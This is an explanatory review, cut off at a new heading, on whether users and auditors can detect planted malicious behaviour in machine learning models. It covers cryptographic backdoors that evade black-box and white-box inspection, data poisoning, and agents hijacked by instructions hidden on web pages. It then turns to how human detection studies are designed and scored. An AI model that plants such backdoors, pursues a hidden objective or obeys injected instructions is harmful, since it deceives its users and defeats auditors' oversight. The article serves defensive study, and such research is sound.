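# Can users and auditors detect malicious behaviour in deployed machine learning models? The evidence from human-subject studies

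## Malicious behaviour in a deployed model, and who can see what

A machine learning model is a computer program whose behaviour comes mainly from examples. During training, an algorithm adjusts a large set of numbers, called weights, until the model's outputs fit the examples well, and nobody writes down the resulting rules. Most of the banks, hospitals, software firms and individuals that use such models rely on one that somebody else trained. Whoever trained the model, or supplied part of what went into it, could have planted behaviour that its users would reject if they knew about it. Security researchers have spent about a decade studying such attacks and programs that search for them. Fewer studies have tested how many people notice tampering in models, code, data or agents.

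Malicious behaviour is behaviour that someone planted in a model to harm or steer the people who rely on it. It differs from error and bias in its origin but often looks the same. A loan model that misreads a smudged income figure makes an error. A loan model that refuses more applicants from one district because past loan officers did is biased. Neither outcome has to be one that anybody wanted. If a member of the training team arranged those refusals to drive down house prices in the district, the refusals would be malicious, even though the applicants would receive the same letters.

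Planted and accidental faults are also hard to separate in practice. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, report on a multi-year programme of IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. They found that models often learn exploitable weaknesses on their own from shortcuts in the training data, such as always associating cows with grass. An outsider who discovers such a "natural" weakness can use it much as an attacker uses a planted one. A person can therefore notice and report a wrong answer without realising that someone planted the fault behind it.

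### Four kinds of planted behaviour

A backdoor, which many authors call a trojan, is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain feature, called the trigger. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the hypothetical example of a bank that hires an outside company to train a model for loan applications. The model is accurate, but the company has arranged that a tiny change to an application, such as to the last digits of the amount requested, always produces an approval. The company privately sells that change to customers.

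Data poisoning means planting training examples that teach a model unwanted behaviour. A spammer who gets enough messages containing the same odd phrase labelled "not spam" can teach a mail provider's filter to pass any message with that phrase. Reese and colleagues give the example of an intrusion detector poisoned to let an attacker's traffic through. Poisoning is a method of attack, and a backdoor is one possible result. Attackers with more access can edit the weights directly or write an architectural backdoor into the code that defines the model's structure. Retraining does not remove an architectural backdoor.

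AI agents take actions such as sending mail or buying things. A compromised agent works against its user because someone tampered with its inputs, memory or tools, though the model itself may be sound. For example, a travel assistant might book a hotel's most expensive room after reading an instruction that the owner hid on the hotel's web page. A hidden objective is an aim that a model pursues without telling the user. For example, a shopping chatbot might steer every question about headphones towards one brand because its operator has a deal with the manufacturer. A hidden objective needs no trigger and may show in every conversation, though each recommendation can look reasonable on its own.

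### Who can inspect what

People's ability to notice malicious behaviour depends first on which parts of the system they can inspect. The table shows what four parties can usually access. This access varies with the contract and the product, and it varies most for auditors.

| | Outputs | Code | Training data | Weights | Logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End user | Only their own results | No | No | No | Their own history, and an agent's record of actions if the product shows one |
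| Developer who downloads a model | Any input they choose to try | Yes, the code supplied with the model | Seldom | Yes | Those of their own deployment, none from training |
| Outside auditor | Any input, within the agreed limits | By agreement | By agreement | By agreement | By agreement |
| Maker | Any input | Yes | Yes, though often too much to read | Yes | Training logs, and usage logs where the maker hosts the model |

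A developer who downloads a model gets a full copy of it but almost no information about its history. Anyone can publish a model on Hugging Face, the largest public hub, and malicious files have already been found there. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* that people who download a model cannot see how its publisher trained it and must judge it from the weights alone. IARPA's programme concentrated on inspecting finished models for the same reason.

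Auditors with black-box access can send inputs and read outputs, while those with white-box access can also read the model itself, including its weights, and, under some definitions, the training data. The model's maker can see the most, but may be the attacker or may have inherited the problem from outside data or models. Reese and colleagues judge it impractical for any single organisation to vet all the public data and pre-trained models it builds on.

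### Why use and testing seldom reveal a backdoor

A buyer usually checks a model on examples not used in training and counts the mistakes. This measures average accuracy, which a backdoor barely changes. If the backdoor's trigger occurs in one input in 100,000 and the model gets every such input wrong, accuracy falls by 0.001 percentage points.

The chance of stumbling on the trigger is easy to work out. Let $q$ be the share of inputs that contain it. One randomly chosen test misses it with probability $1-q$, so $n$ independent tests all miss it with probability

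$$(1-q)^n \approx e^{-qn}.$$

If each test has probability $q = 1/100{,}000$ of containing the trigger, the chance that a team never meets it in $n = 10{,}000$ tests is $(1-q)^n$, or about 90%. To have a 95% chance of meeting it at least once, the team needs $(1-q)^n = 0.05$, which gives $n \approx 3/q$, or about 300,000 tests. By the same rule, 10,000 tests without a trigger are good evidence only that $q$ is below about 3 in 10,000, which is thirty times the actual rate in this example.

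A reviewer who triggers the backdoor may still not notice it, because an unwarranted loan approval looks like any other approval. If reviewers recognise the bad output half the time, the number of tests needed doubles to 600,000. Ordinary use provides plenty of inputs, but nobody compares them. A service with ten million requests a day would set off this backdoor about a hundred times daily, but a person who makes a thousand requests in a year has a 1% chance of encountering it. Any visible pattern would be in the logs, which users cannot read.

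All of this assumes that the trigger turns up by chance in the test inputs, and the attacker decides whether it does. Some triggers occur naturally. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes a tax authority whose outsourced fraud detector clears everyone on a secret list of favoured people. Those people file returns every year, so $q$ is small but not zero. In a second version, the trigger is a precise way of writing the address, which only the attacker can work out. If a trigger is one exact string of 128 random bits, $3/q$ is roughly $10^{39}$, which is far too many random tests to run.

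### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that some backdoors are undetectable even if the auditor searches for them or reads the weights instead of sampling inputs at random. They define a backdoor as two procedures. One trains a classifier and produces a secret key, and the other uses the key to turn any input into a very similar input with a different result. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the tampered classifier from an honestly trained one with more than a negligible advantage over guessing. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the size of the problem. The limit applies equally to an expert with software tools and to an AI auditor.

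Their first construction works for any model and uses digital signatures, which also let software check that an update comes from its publisher. The holder of a secret key can sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but nobody can forge one without the secret key. The attacker adds a signature checker that runs alongside the classifier and treats part of each input as a message and the rest as a possible signature. Ordinary inputs fail the check, and the classifier's output is unchanged. When an input carries a valid signature, the checker sets the output instead. A tester without the secret key would have to forge a signature to trigger the backdoor.

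This construction assumes only that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Its guarantee of undetectability covers black-box access. Even an auditor who has the code cannot efficiently find an input on which the tampered and original models differ, but the auditor might well notice and question the signature checker in the code, which Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide.

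The second construction holds up against white-box access, for a much narrower class of models. It concerns random Fourier features, a method in which the first layer of a small network consists of random numbers that training never changes. For an input $x$ the classifier computes

$$h(x) = \operatorname{sgn}\Big(\sum_i w_i \cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i, x\rangle + b_i)\big)\Big),$$

where the $g_i$ and $b_i$ are random and training sets only the $w_i$. The attacker follows the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and cheats solely in drawing the random numbers. Each $g_i$ looks like ordinary noise, but its inner product with a secret vector $k$ lies close to a whole number plus one half. Adding $k$ to the input therefore shifts every cosine by about half a turn, which reverses its sign. When all the terms reverse, so does the verdict.

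An auditor would have to solve the continuous learning with errors problem to spot the doctored numbers. This is at least as hard as finding approximately shortest vectors in arbitrary lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. A similar construction for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, a common building block, relies on the difficulty of the planted clique problem, which is to tell a random network of links from one in which somebody has hidden a fully connected group. Both backdoors are triggered by changing an input $x$ to $x + k$, so anyone who obtains one input before and after the change can subtract to recover $k$ and use it at will. In the signature version, by contrast, seeing old triggers does not help anyone make a new one.

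In *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) implemented the second construction with ordinary numerical software, which shows that the attack is practical to build. Their statistical tests found no difference between clean and tampered models, but this adds little evidence of undetectability, since a few standard tests can miss a difference for many reasons. The guarantee of undetectability comes from the lattice assumption, which they did not set out to test.

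Choudhary and colleagues extended white-box undetectability to pre-trained image classifiers with many layers. They add a faint signal to some of the weights and cover it with random noise, so that finding the signal is as hard as a statistical problem related to planted clique. On one standard image set, the trigger worked more than 93% of the time, and three existing detectors had an average advantage of 0.12, where 0 is guessing. However, the proof compares the tampered model with a noisy copy of the original rather than the original itself. Accuracy on clean images also fell by 1.5 to about 8 points, which a buyer with a trustworthy baseline might notice.

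For language models, the most relevant reply is Kaneko's *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026), which argues that a defender can recover the trigger rule of a backdoor installed by poisoning. The paper considers attackers who can act only through the labels of poisoned training examples, the usual set-up in research on language models. If training on those examples installs the rule, then a defender with white-box access and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same procedure to learn it. A rule too hard to learn cannot be installed this way. In experiments on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, a simple secret rule was both installable and recoverable, and a cryptographically hard one was neither. However, the defender must already have examples of triggered inputs. Kaneko explicitly distinguishes recovering a rule from discovering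 that a backdoor exists, and a person with no reason for suspicion faces the second task.

### The assumptions after the results of 2026

None of the cryptographic and complexity results of 2026 overturns an assumption behind the 2022 theorem, although several came near enough to need checking.

The black-box half assumes that one-way functions exist. They can exist only if P ≠ NP, roughly the claim that some problems with easily checked answers are hard to solve, which is still unproved. In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. Researchers have regarded it as a warm-up for P ≠ NP since the late 1970s (Aaronson, 2026, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*). The result is consistent with the assumption that one-way functions exist but does not prove it.

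Attacks on particular signature schemes matter less than they might seem to. *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) discusses a method for recovering secret keys in HAWK, a proposed scheme. This would be a problem for an attacker who had built a backdoor on HAWK, but the theorem allows any secure signature scheme, and one can be built from any one-way function. The same reasoning applies to the joint statement of 5 December 2026, in which OpenAI and Anthropic reported weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies have withheld the details, but they said the weaknesses do not affect the US post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers.

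Anthropic's work on lattices, published at the end of November, came closest to threatening the white-box half. One of its four papers gives a new quantum attack. *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that the other three support the security of lattice cryptography. The attack exploits extra algebraic structure that designers build into lattices to make encryption faster. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) explains that the attack makes certain structured lattices of enormous size easier to break than generic ones. The backdoor theorem relies on arbitrary lattices, which have no such structure. Anthropic found no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices and no better classical attack on any mainstream lattice system, according to *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings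 on Lattice Cryptography* (CIRG, 2026), a statement by a panel of cryptographers.

CIRG also mentions separate attacks on structured lattices that use OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that a basic logic problem takes exponential time. These attacks run in slightly less than exponential time. The theorem rules out detection only by polynomial-time observers, so the refutation does not contradict it, though attackers may need longer keys for the same margin of safety. An earlier claim would have seriously weakened the theorem if it had held, because it concerned learning with errors, the problem on which the backdoor's hardness assumption is based. *Is Some Lattice-Based Post-Quantum Cryptography Broken?*, by fprox, set out the possible consequences, and fprox later added "No!" to the title.

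The ReLU backdoor and the image classifiers of Choudhary and colleagues rely on the planted clique assumption, which also remains unbroken. *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted $\Theta(\sqrt{n})$-cliques* (2026) states that after decades of effort, nobody has a polynomial-time algorithm for finding hidden cliques much smaller than the square root of the number of nodes in the graph. The evidence for this assumption is weaker than for lattice assumptions, because much of it consists of proofs that particular families of algorithms fail.

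### Removing a backdoor without finding it

The theorem concerns detection, but a defender may be able to stop a backdoor without detecting it. In 2022 Goldwasser and colleagues examined three ways to do this. First, a client can demand proof that the trainer ran the agreed algorithm, but the proof must also cover the random numbers, and it does not help a client who is paying for the trainer's expertise as well as for computing power. Second, the client can train the model further. This is unreliable, because the researchers showed how to rebuild any network, with one extra layer, so that its outputs are identical and gradient descent, the standard training method, leaves it completely unchanged. Third, the client can add random noise around each input and average the model's answers. This cancels small triggers, but it fails if the attacker knows how much noise to expect and uses a larger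 change.

The 2024 paper by Goldwasser and colleagues develops a stronger idea, which is to remove malicious behaviour without first detecting it. The paper compares this to washing one's hands, which removes invisible germs and does no harm if there were none. The method goes back to the self-correcting programs of the 1980s. For example, suppose a program adds two numbers, with wraparound at some maximum, and gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To compute $x + y$, the user chooses a random $u$, has the program compute $x + u$ and $y - u$, and then has it add the two results. All three answers are correct about 61% of the time, so repeating the procedure with fresh random numbers and taking the majority answer almost always gives the right sum. An attacker who had corrupted the program at exactly $x$ and $y$ would gain nothing, because the user never asks it for $x + y$ directly.

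Applying this to a learned model requires assumptions about the world, though none about the supplier. The correct answers must follow a pattern that allows such a detour, for instance by lying close to a linear or polynomial function of the inputs. Addition has that structure, but it is far less clear whether creditworthiness or tax fraud does. Goldwasser and colleagues call their results preliminary evidence that the approach could work on real systems. Practice lags behind the theory, and after several years of trials, Reese and colleagues list complete removal among the unsolved problems. They report that the methods in IARPA's programme reduced the threat, but a defender who had applied them still could not be certain that the model was clean.

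## How detection studies are designed and scored

No existing method can certify that a model is free of malicious behaviour, so the people who rely on models depend partly on someone noticing when one misbehaves. To measure how often people notice, researchers plant malicious behaviour in a model, a dataset, a piece of code or an agent, and record what participants do. Because the researchers planted it, they know the right answer for every case. The detection rate depends heavily on how they set up the study, so two careful studies of the same attack can report quite different rates.

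### Choices that shape the result

The study's designer decides how much evidence the planted behaviour leaves. A chatbot that recommends the same brand of headphones in every answer leaves a visible pattern, but participants can't tell that a travel assistant has dropped the cheapest room from its list unless they can look up the hotel's prices elsewhere. If participants have no way to check, a low detection rate reflects the study materials more than their ability. Giving participants a clean version for comparison makes the task easier. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Hide and Seek*, asked people to judge altered images both with and without the clean original beside them. Someone who downloads a model rarely has a clean original, so side-by-side results are best read as an upper limit on detection in practice.

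In the warned condition, participants know that something malicious could be present. For example, the participants in *Phishing vulnerability compounded by older age, apolipoprotein E e4 genotype, and lower cognition* rated 40 emails and knew that some were phishing. In the unaware condition, participants believe they are doing an ordinary task. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 people everyday and professional jobs to do with a compromised AI agent, and asked only afterwards whether they had noticed anything "unusual or questionable". Most users of a deployed model are in the unaware position, while a specialist looking for backdoors is in the warned one.

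It is hard to keep participants fully unaware. Everyone in the study by Li and colleagues saw some kind of security notice, even if it was only a general disclaimer at the start. Asking participants whether they noticed anything odd also alerts them to whatever comes next, which is a good reason to save the question for the end. By then, however, they may have forgotten a passing doubt, or may construct one in hindsight.

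Only some studies include clean cases, which contain no attack. All nine scenarios that Li and colleagues built contained an attack, so the study did not measure how many people would have reported something odd about an uncompromised agent. If 8% of participants reported something odd about a compromised agent, and 8% would have done the same with an uncompromised one, the study would have found no detection. This seems a real possibility because AI agents sometimes behave oddly without having been attacked.

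Researchers also have to decide how much time participants will spend. *Email fraud*, a study of who falls for phishing, varied the instructions about speed and told some participants they had only five minutes. Li and colleagues gave each person three of their nine scenarios, because all nine would have taken more than two hours and tired people out. A generous time limit may be unrealistic, since a busy developer may spend very little time on a file that appears to work.

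Finally, researchers have to decide what counts as detection. The loosest standard is a vague sense that something is wrong. Li and colleagues counted both "Yes" and "Unsure" as noticing, and separately scored whether the person could describe the attack. Among people who saw only the general disclaimer, 8.6% met the looser standard and 2.7% the stricter one. A vague suspicion may be enough to make a user stop and ask for help, but someone fixing the system needs to know roughly what is wrong.

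A third standard is whether people act differently. In *Phish Out of Water*, Jacobs, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) sent simulated phishing emails to more than 50,000 Walmart employees. The report rate was 16.81% and the click rate 7.22%, so at least three quarters of the time employees did neither. In those cases they may have recognised the email and deleted it, or never read it. Behaviour is therefore an imperfect guide to what people noticed, and people can also recognise a manipulation and still be influenced by it.

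### Hits, false alarms and sensitivity

A study that includes both malicious and clean cases produces two rates. The hit rate $H$ is the share of malicious cases that participants flag, and the false-alarm rate $F$ is the share of clean cases that they flag. The hit rate means little on its own, because a participant who flags every case has a hit rate of 100%.

Signal detection theory combines the two rates in a way that separates skill from caution. It assumes that every case gives the reviewer some amount of suspicion. The amounts for clean cases follow a bell curve, and those for malicious cases follow a second bell curve of the same width, shifted upwards. The reviewer flags a case when the suspicion passes some threshold. Sensitivity, written $d'$, is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. The criterion, $c$, is the position of the threshold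 relative to the midpoint between them. Both follow from the two rates:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)].$$

Here $z(p)$ is the point on a standard bell curve that has a share $p$ of the area to its left. So $z(0.5) = 0$, $z(0.84)$ is about 1 and $z(0.16)$ is about −1.

A hypothetical reviewer who flags 60% of malicious cases and 20% of clean ones has $z(0.60) = 0.25$ and $z(0.20) = -0.84$, which gives $d' \approx 1.1$ and $c \approx 0.29$. A $d'$ of 0 means that a reviewer cannot tell malicious cases from clean ones. At a $d'$ of 3, a reviewer with a neutral criterion would catch 93% of malicious cases and wrongly flag 7% of clean ones. The hypothetical reviewer therefore has some ability but is far from reliable. The positive $c$ means that this reviewer is mildly reluctant to flag cases.

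The same reviewer could become stricter without getting better or worse at the task. If $c$ rose to 1.0 while $d'$ stayed at 1.1, the hit rate would fall to 33% and the false-alarm rate to 6%. Someone who looked only at hits would conclude that the reviewer's skill had almost halved.

The calculation of $d'$ assumes that suspicion varies equally among malicious and clean cases, which may well be false for planted behaviour. If some attacks are blatant and others nearly invisible, suspicion varies more among the malicious cases, and the calculated $d'$ then changes somewhat with the criterion. Researchers can check for this by collecting graded ratings instead of yes-or-no answers.

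Another solution is to show people a clean and a malicious case together and ask which is which. Everyone has to choose one, so a general reluctance to flag has no effect. Under the same assumptions, the share of correct choices is the area of the standard bell curve below $d'/\sqrt{2}$. This is 78% for the invented reviewer, compared with 50% for guessing. Studies can also use pairs to ask which case people prefer, but that is a different question. *Architectural Neural Backdoors from First Principles* (Langford, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) reports that developers who reviewed model code identified the backdoor in 37% of cases and preferred the backdoored model in 33% of comparisons.

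In an unaware study, each person may see only one case, because the question at the end reveals what the study is testing. Researchers can then assign some people to a malicious case and others to a clean one, and calculate $H$ from the first group and $F$ from the second. The resulting $d'$ describes the groups rather than any single participant.

### What a flag is worth

Suppose a reviewer examines 1,000 cases, half of them malicious. The reviewer flags 300 of the 500 malicious cases and 100 of the 500 clean ones, so 300 of the 400 flags, or 75%, are correct.

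Now suppose that one case in 1,000 is malicious, and the same reviewer examines 100,000 cases. There are 100 malicious cases, of which the reviewer flags 60, and 99,900 clean ones, of which the reviewer flags 19,980. A flag is right 60 times out of 20,040, or about 0.3% of the time. In general, if $\pi$ is the prevalence, meaning the share of cases that are malicious,

$$P(\text{malicious} \mid \text{flag}) = \frac{\pi H}{\pi H + (1-\pi)F}.$$

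The table applies this formula to four reviewers with the same sensitivity, $d' = 1.1$, and different criteria.

| Criterion $c$ | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Flags that are right, half malicious | Flags that are right, 1 in 1,000 malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 85% | 48% | 64% | 0.2% |
| 0.29 | 60% | 20% | 75% | 0.3% |
| 1.0 | 33% | 6% | 84% | 0.5% |
| 2.0 | 7% | 0.5% | 93% | 1.3% |

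Being stricter about flagging cases helps little. The strictest of the four reviewers misses 93% of the malicious cases, and at the lower prevalence, 99 in 100 of that reviewer's flags are still wrong. To do much better, reviewers would need to distinguish malicious from benign cases more accurately or have another source of evidence.

More reviewers are one such source. Each flag from a reviewer with a 60% hit rate and a 20% false-alarm rate multiplies the odds that a case is malicious by $H/F = 3$. If the odds start at 1 to 999, seven such reviewers must all flag the same case before it is more likely malicious than not. This assumes that their mistakes are independent. In practice, reviewers probably tend to wrongly flag the same confusing but innocent cases, so extra reviewers add less evidence.

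A flag that is right 0.3% of the time can still be useful if following it up takes little effort, since it triples the odds that the model is malicious. In breast cancer screening, for example, a suspicious mammogram leads to further tests, not directly to treatment. But following up on a suspicious model may require an expensive audit that gives no clear answer, and an organisation that received 20,000 such flags would probably start ignoring them.

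The figure of one in 1,000 is only an illustration, since nobody has a good estimate of how many deployed models contain planted behaviour. The relevant prevalence for an end user could be far lower. If one model in 1,000 had a backdoor and its trigger appeared in one input in 100,000, one output in 100 million would be malicious.

### Rare targets are easier to miss

This arithmetic kept the hit rate fixed while the prevalence changed, but people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rarer, which is known as the low-prevalence effect. In 2005 the psychologists Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to search for targets in cluttered images, somewhat like those that airport baggage screeners see. *The Impact of Target Base Rate on Training and Transfer of Learning* (Madhavan, Gonzalez and Brown, 2013) summarises the results. The volunteers missed 7% of targets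 when half the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did and 30% when one in a hundred did.

Later studies have mostly confirmed this finding. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. On average, the criterion was 1.8 standard deviations stricter at low prevalence, a very large shift, while sensitivity showed no reliable change. People could still tell targets from non-targets about as well, but they needed more evidence before reporting a target. Smaller studies tended to find larger shifts, which could be a sign of publication bias, although Caruso and colleagues think real differences between the studies are a more likely explanation. Fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had enough data to be included.

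Most of those experiments set low prevalence at 2% to 5%, which is still very high for a backdoor. *The ultra-rare-item effect* (Mitroff and Biggs, 2013) studied rarer targets, using millions of trials from a computer game in which players looked for illegal items. According to the Association for Psychological Science, in *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

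The closest thing to a field test comes from medicine. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 100 old mammograms to the normal workload of a hospital's 14 breast radiologists over nine months. Half of the mammograms showed cancer, but they were added slowly enough that cancers made up only about 1% of what the radiologists read. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 mammograms in a single laboratory session and missed 12%. The false alarm rate was 20% in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, a difference that could be due to chance.

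By the formulas above, the criterion rose from −0.28 to 0.16. $d'$ fell from 1.8 to 1.4, but with only 50 cases of each kind in the clinic, a gap of that size could easily be chance. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the two settings differed in more than prevalence. They could not have raised the share of cancers in the clinic to 50% without the radiologists noticing, and reading thousands of normal mammograms in a laboratory would have taken far too long.

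There is less agreement about why the effect occurs. Wolfe and colleagues suggested that people who keep finding nothing start to give up sooner. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, argued that in many misses, people see the target but have already pressed the usual key. Their volunteers missed 10%, 19% and 31% of targets when prevalence was 50%, 10% and 2%, respectively. A second group, who could press a key to correct their last answer, missed 4%, 10% and 10%. However, Miyazaki (2015), in *Influence of being videotaped on the prevalence effect during visual search*, notes that being able to correct answers made only a marginal difference in later experiments with harder searches. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute the misses mainly to drifting attention.

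How far the prevalence effect, people's tendency to miss more targets when targets are rare, applies to AI oversight depends on its cause. Slips of the finger should be rare in a ten-minute code review, but drifting attention and an expectation of finding nothing could easily affect somebody approving an agent's hundredth routine action. Nearly all of the evidence comes from image searches, so applying it to code or conversation is an extrapolation. *Hacking The Human*, by Sawyer and Hancock, came closer to these settings by using an email task, and treated the prevalence effect as a possible form of cyberattack. An attacker could exploit the effect by choosing how rarely a backdoor acts.

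This suggests that studies in which participants are warned and many cases are malicious overstate detection in the field. Participants expect to find something, so they set a lower threshold for calling a case malicious, and seeing malicious cases often keeps it low. If ordinary working conditions moved the invented reviewer's criterion from 0.29 to 1.0, a 60% hit rate in a study would correspond to 33% in practice. The rate would be even lower for people who were not looking for malicious behaviour.

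Caruso and colleagues found that the criterion shift was larger, by nearly one standard deviation, when participants learned after every answer whether they had been right. Users of a deployed model hardly ever get such feedback, so their shift may be smaller. In some classification tasks without feedback, people instead widen their idea of what counts as a target as real targets become rare, which would produce more false alarms rather than more misses. But Fleck and Mitroff gave no feedback and still found the usual increase in misses, so a lack of feedback does not reliably prevent it.

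Nobody has found an easy way to stop people from missing more targets when targets are rare. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven earlier attempts, such as forcing people to slow down or having them search in pairs. Only inserting short bursts of frequent targets with feedback raised detection, and it also raised false alarms.

### Small groups and repeated judgements

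Specialists are expensive and hard to recruit, so many detection studies are small. If 12 of 20 reviewers flag a backdoor, the observed rate is 60%, but another 20 reviewers would probably give a different figure. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty: if researchers repeated the study many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. For small samples a good choice is the Wilson interval,

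$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96,$$

where $\hat p$ is the observed rate and $n$ the number of people. For 12 out of 20 it runs from 39% to 78%. If 4 of another 20 reviewers flag a clean file, the interval for the false-alarm rate runs from 8% to 42%. The two intervals overlap slightly, and the approximate interval for $d'$ is 0.3 to 1.9, which covers everything from hardly any ability to a good deal. With 200 people in each group it would narrow to between 0.8 and 1.4.

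When nobody in a study detects anything, the simplest textbook confidence interval, $\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, contains only zero, even though the study hasn't proved that detection never happens. A better approach is to calculate how high the true detection rate could be before a result of zero detections would be very surprising.

If none of $n$ participants notice the malicious behaviour, the true detection rate could still be as high as $1 - 0.05^{1/n}$, or roughly $3/n$, at 95% confidence. This upper bound is 26% for 10 people, 14% for 20 and 3% for 100. In one scenario, Li and colleagues report a detection rate of 0.0% for technical professionals and 8.1% for other users. If only about 20 professionals were tested, their true rate could be well above 8.1%, so the result would not show that professionals do worse.

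$d'$ also has no finite value when either rate is exactly 0 or 1, because $z(0)$ and $z(1)$ are infinite. Caruso and colleagues used a common correction, which replaces 0 with $1/(2N)$ and 1 with $1 - 1/(2N)$, where $N$ is the number of cases behind the rate. The corrected $d'$ therefore depends on the number of cases. A reviewer with a 60% hit rate and no false alarms gets a $d'$ of 2.2 after 20 clean cases and 2.8 after 100.

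Researchers often ask each participant to judge many cases so that they can collect more data from a small group. Liu and colleagues collected more than 30,000 judgements of images from about 1,500 responses. But judgements by the same person are not independent, because a careful person tends to be careful throughout. If each person judges $m$ cases and two judgements by the same person have a correlation of $\rho$, the variance of the average grows by a factor of about $1 + (m-1)\rho$. With 20 people, 10 cases each and $\rho = 0.3$, the factor is 3.7, so the 200 judgements carry about as much information as 54 independent ones. The margin of error on a 60% hit rate rises from 7 percentage points to 13.

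Pooling judgements can also make it unclear what a percentage is a share of. Li and colleagues report an overall detection rate of 14.1%, but also report that 85 of the 303 participants (28%) perceived an attack. These figures are consistent if 14.1% is a share of the 909 judgements, with each participant making one in each of three scenarios. They also report two sets of sizes for their three groups, 101, 103 and 99 people in one place and 183, 60 and 60 in another, and each group's confidence interval depends on which set is correct.

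The cases in a detection study are a sample, just as the participants are. Having a thousand people judge the same backdoor can establish precisely how visible that backdoor is, but provides very little evidence about other backdoors. A study of backdoors in general needs to include several, and its analysis should allow for differences between cases as well as between people.

### Who takes part, and what researchers may hide from them

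An unaware study only works if the researchers hide its purpose. Li and colleagues did so with an ethics board's approval. Participants consented and knew they could withdraw without penalty, but they did not know about the attacks. Afterwards the researchers disclosed the attacks and explained why they had concealed them.

Researchers need to debrief participants to correct any false information they may have absorbed from a tampered system, for example about health or money. Some participants will feel foolish or become suspicious of tools that work well. It is also good practice to let participants withdraw their data once they know what the study was about, since their original consent covered something else. Debriefed participants can't take part in another study that requires them to be unaware of the tampering, and on a crowdwork platform they may tell others about it.

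Evans and colleagues used a method that hides less from participants. Their radiologists agreed beforehand to take part in a study, and test cases then arrived unannounced in their normal work. None of the radiologists reported recognising a test case. The files carried invented names, and a radiologist who tried to enter an abnormal result was then told that the case was a test, which kept the result out of the official records. Evans and colleagues suggest that hospitals could use the method routinely to check quality. It also seems well suited to organisations that employ people to supervise AI systems, because it measures detection at a realistic prevalence and with consent. It does not suit ordinary users, who have no employer to arrange it.

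Crowdworkers are much easier to recruit than specialists. Li and colleagues hired theirs on Prolific at €9 an hour and accepted only people with an approval rate of at least 98%. Such rules filter out careless workers, but they also select people who are good at completing tasks as instructed. Workers with a rating to protect have a reason to finish the job rather than complain about the software. A professional code reviewer knows what normal code looks like and may have a duty to object.

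Expertise does not necessarily solve the problem of rare targets. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between professionals and novices in the size of the criterion shift. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) cites evidence of the effect in radiologists, airport screeners and drivers. Professionals may well have a higher $d'$ in their own field and still become less willing to report targets as they become rare.

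### Do low stakes make people careless?

A common objection to laboratory results is that people are more vigilant in the field than the studies suggest, because they have more at stake. A developer who approves a malicious package at work might lose a job, while a participant who approves one for an imaginary company loses nothing.

The mammography study is probably the best evidence against it. The radiologists missed more cancers when they believed they were reading real patients' scans than when they knew they were in an experiment. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation should, if anything, have been higher in the clinic. Prevalence changed at the same time, so this does not show that stakes are irrelevant, but any extra care the radiologists took did not make up for cancer being rarer in the clinic.

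Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* argues that people have surprisingly little voluntary control over the low-prevalence effect, and that reminding oneself of the importance of a search does not remove it. Hadjipanayi, Ludwig and Kent (2023), in *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, found that rewards reduced the effect, although prevalence had more influence when the two conflicted. Some designers offer rewards in their studies for this reason, as *Email fraud* did with a cash prize draw for the most accurate participants.

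Results from real workplaces do not suggest widespread vigilance either. The Walmart employees, who were using their real work email, left about five in six simulated attacks unreported. Laboratories can also make people more careful than usual. Almost everyone in a laboratory knows they are being watched, and Miyazaki cites evidence that people who know this shift their criterion to avoid mistakes.

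The objection is strongest for studies that don't warn participants about malicious behaviour and that recruit crowdworkers, who have no personal interest in which fictional candidate gets a job. Some may notice a problem but not care enough to mention it. People handling their own money or treating their own patients might do better, and a study could test this by having participants spend part of their real payment through the agent. The objection is much weaker for studies that warn participants, because their only task is to look for the malicious case, and both the warning and the high proportion of malicious cases raise detection rates.

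## Reviewing the code that defines a model

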